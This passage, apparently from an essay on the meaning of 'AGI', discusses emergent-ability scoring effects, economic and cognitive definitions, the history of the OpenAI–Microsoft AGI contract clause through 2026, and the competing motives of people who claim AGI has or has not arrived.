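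Goertzel's reply rescues "more general" without telling us when a system becomes general. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig add a reason to doubt that there is a natural starting point. They cite research by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo on abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow, which may be an effect of all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a model has to give a five-digit answer and has the same chance of getting each digit right, independently of the others. If that chance rises from 50% to 90%, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from

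0.5⁵ ≈ 3% to 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

so a gradual improvement can look like a new ability. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig conclude that general intelligence is continuous. If they are right, the date on which AGI "arrived" is partly a choice about where to draw a line.

### The economic definition

Chalmers thinks that arguments about words can be worthwhile. When a law or a contract depends on a word, people have to settle what it means. He mentions the Monty Python sketch in which a customer pays five pounds for an argument and complains that he is getting only contradiction. For several years, a deal worth billions of dollars also depended on the meaning of "AGI".

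OpenAI's charter requires an AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Hassabis has defined AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Meeting one definition doesn't guarantee meeting the other. A company might sell a thousand separate programs, each better than people at one job. Together they could do most valuable work, though none of them would be general. And a system that matched people at every mental task might still be unable to lay bricks or bathe a patient. If enough valuable work is physical, that system could meet Hassabis's definition but not the charter's.

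The economic value of a task also changes. If AI made translation almost free, translation would make up less of the economy, and the work that AI couldn't do would make up more. So AI could keep improving without getting much closer to meeting the charter's definition. Goldfeder and colleagues complain that nobody can assess a system against this definition, because the set of tasks to test keeps growing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to making economic value the main measure.

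OpenAI hasn't always described AGI in economic terms. In July 2019, it wrote that an AGI would master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person could, like a combination of Curie, Turing and Bach (OpenAI, 2019). That is a much higher standard than doing what most people can.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI gave that description in its announcement of a $1 billion investment by Microsoft. To raise money without building products, it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. VentureBeat later reported that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI. Microsoft's licences would not cover an AGI system. OpenAI could therefore have cut off Microsoft, its largest partner, from its best technology by deciding that the word "AGI" applied to that technology.

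The programmer Simon Willison points out that the charter's definition is too vague for a contract. His *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information about an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under it, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. That test depends on profit, so a dull but very popular product could count as AGI even if a brilliant system that nobody wanted to buy did not.

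In October 2025 the companies agreed that OpenAI could no longer declare AGI without verification by an independent panel of experts (Microsoft, 2025). Verification would have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing agreement with Microsoft. It would also have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise have lasted until 2030. But Microsoft could keep using OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any developed after AGI, so a declaration could no longer end its access.

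In a joint statement with Microsoft on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged but did not state it. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms without mentioning AGI. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from this phrase that the AGI clause is dead. In July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported that the companies had revised the partnership "again". OpenAI had already announced the main change Malik describes, the loss of exclusivity, in April, so this may not have been a further revision.

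### Who says AGI is here, and in what sense

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra about four months after the April agreement. At a press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but suggested that people might later see Astra as the model that marked its arrival. A reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, according to a New Stack report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Brockman reportedly replied that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, which supports Willison's inference. He also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

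*'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) links the announcement to the charter's economic definition. By that definition the claim is doubtful, because even the newer GPT-6.2 Astra failed every task in Epoch AI's test of its own work.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said in 2026 that AGI was here, but he was answering a question about an AI that could run a billion-dollar company. That is an economic test too, but it is narrower than OpenAI's because a company can become very valuable by doing one thing well. Mustafa Suleyman had earlier proposed a smaller version, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into a million dollars online. He called an AI that could do this "artificial capable intelligence" rather than AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought it dubious to equate "capable" with "capitalist".

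Hassabis expects AGI around 2030. This may not contradict Huang's view, because an AI could build a valuable company and still be unable to do many of the mental tasks Hassabis has in mind.

People can also seem to agree when they don't. Brockman, Huang and Agüera y Arcas have all said, more or less firmly, that AGI is here. But Agüera y Arcas counts models from several years before Astra as AGI, while Brockman suggested that Astra might mark the beginning. Chalmers calls such cases verbal agreement, and a count of experts who think AGI has arrived would include many of them.

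Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, The Decoder reports. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have since set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and said they would define what that means when they get there. This goal could be easier to check than AGI, but only if someone defines it before the deadline.

### Charges of motive

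Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suggest four reasons why people are reluctant to accept that AGI exists: doubts about the tests, commitment to rival theories of AI, a wish to keep human beings special, and worry about the economic effects. They share the doubts about the tests, and warn that people tend to credit anything fluent with intelligence. They call this the "Chauncey Gardiner effect", after a film character whom everyone takes seriously because he looks like someone they should. The other three reasons are closer to accusations. For instance, they suspect people who dismiss AI as repackaged human intelligence are often reacting to a threat to their livelihoods.

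Critics make the opposite charge, that people say AGI is here because it helps sell AI. Siegler calls AGI a marketing term and sees no downside for Brockman in using it that way. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that developers choose definitions of intelligence convenient for running benchmarks or selling products, and that a vague, exciting word helps interested parties ask for more power and money.

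Both charges are plausible for some people. Agüera y Arcas works for Google, which sells LLMs. LeCun has long promoted the kind of world model that his paper with Goldfeder recommends. But people's interests don't reliably predict what they will say. Legg also works for Google but disagrees with Agüera y Arcas. Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI stood to gain from a finding that AGI existed and Microsoft stood to lose, although both would have been looking at the same models.

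If someone has a motive to make a claim, as a company does when it describes how well its own model works, that is a good reason not to take their word for it. The motive matters much less when other people can check the evidence. ARC Prize, which doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, published Astra's scores on its own games. Similarly, whether agents act on their saved notes doesn't depend on how the researcher testing them feels about human uniqueness.

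Motives could matter more when the dispute is about a word, since they may explain why someone prefers an easy definition or a hard one. But a definition that suits its author may still be a good one. Changing it after seeing the results is more suspicious. OpenAI published its charter in 2018, eight years before Astra, so the company can't have chosen the economic definition to fit that model. The charter is therefore a fair standard for judging OpenAI's own claim, though people who mean something else by AGI don't have to accept it.
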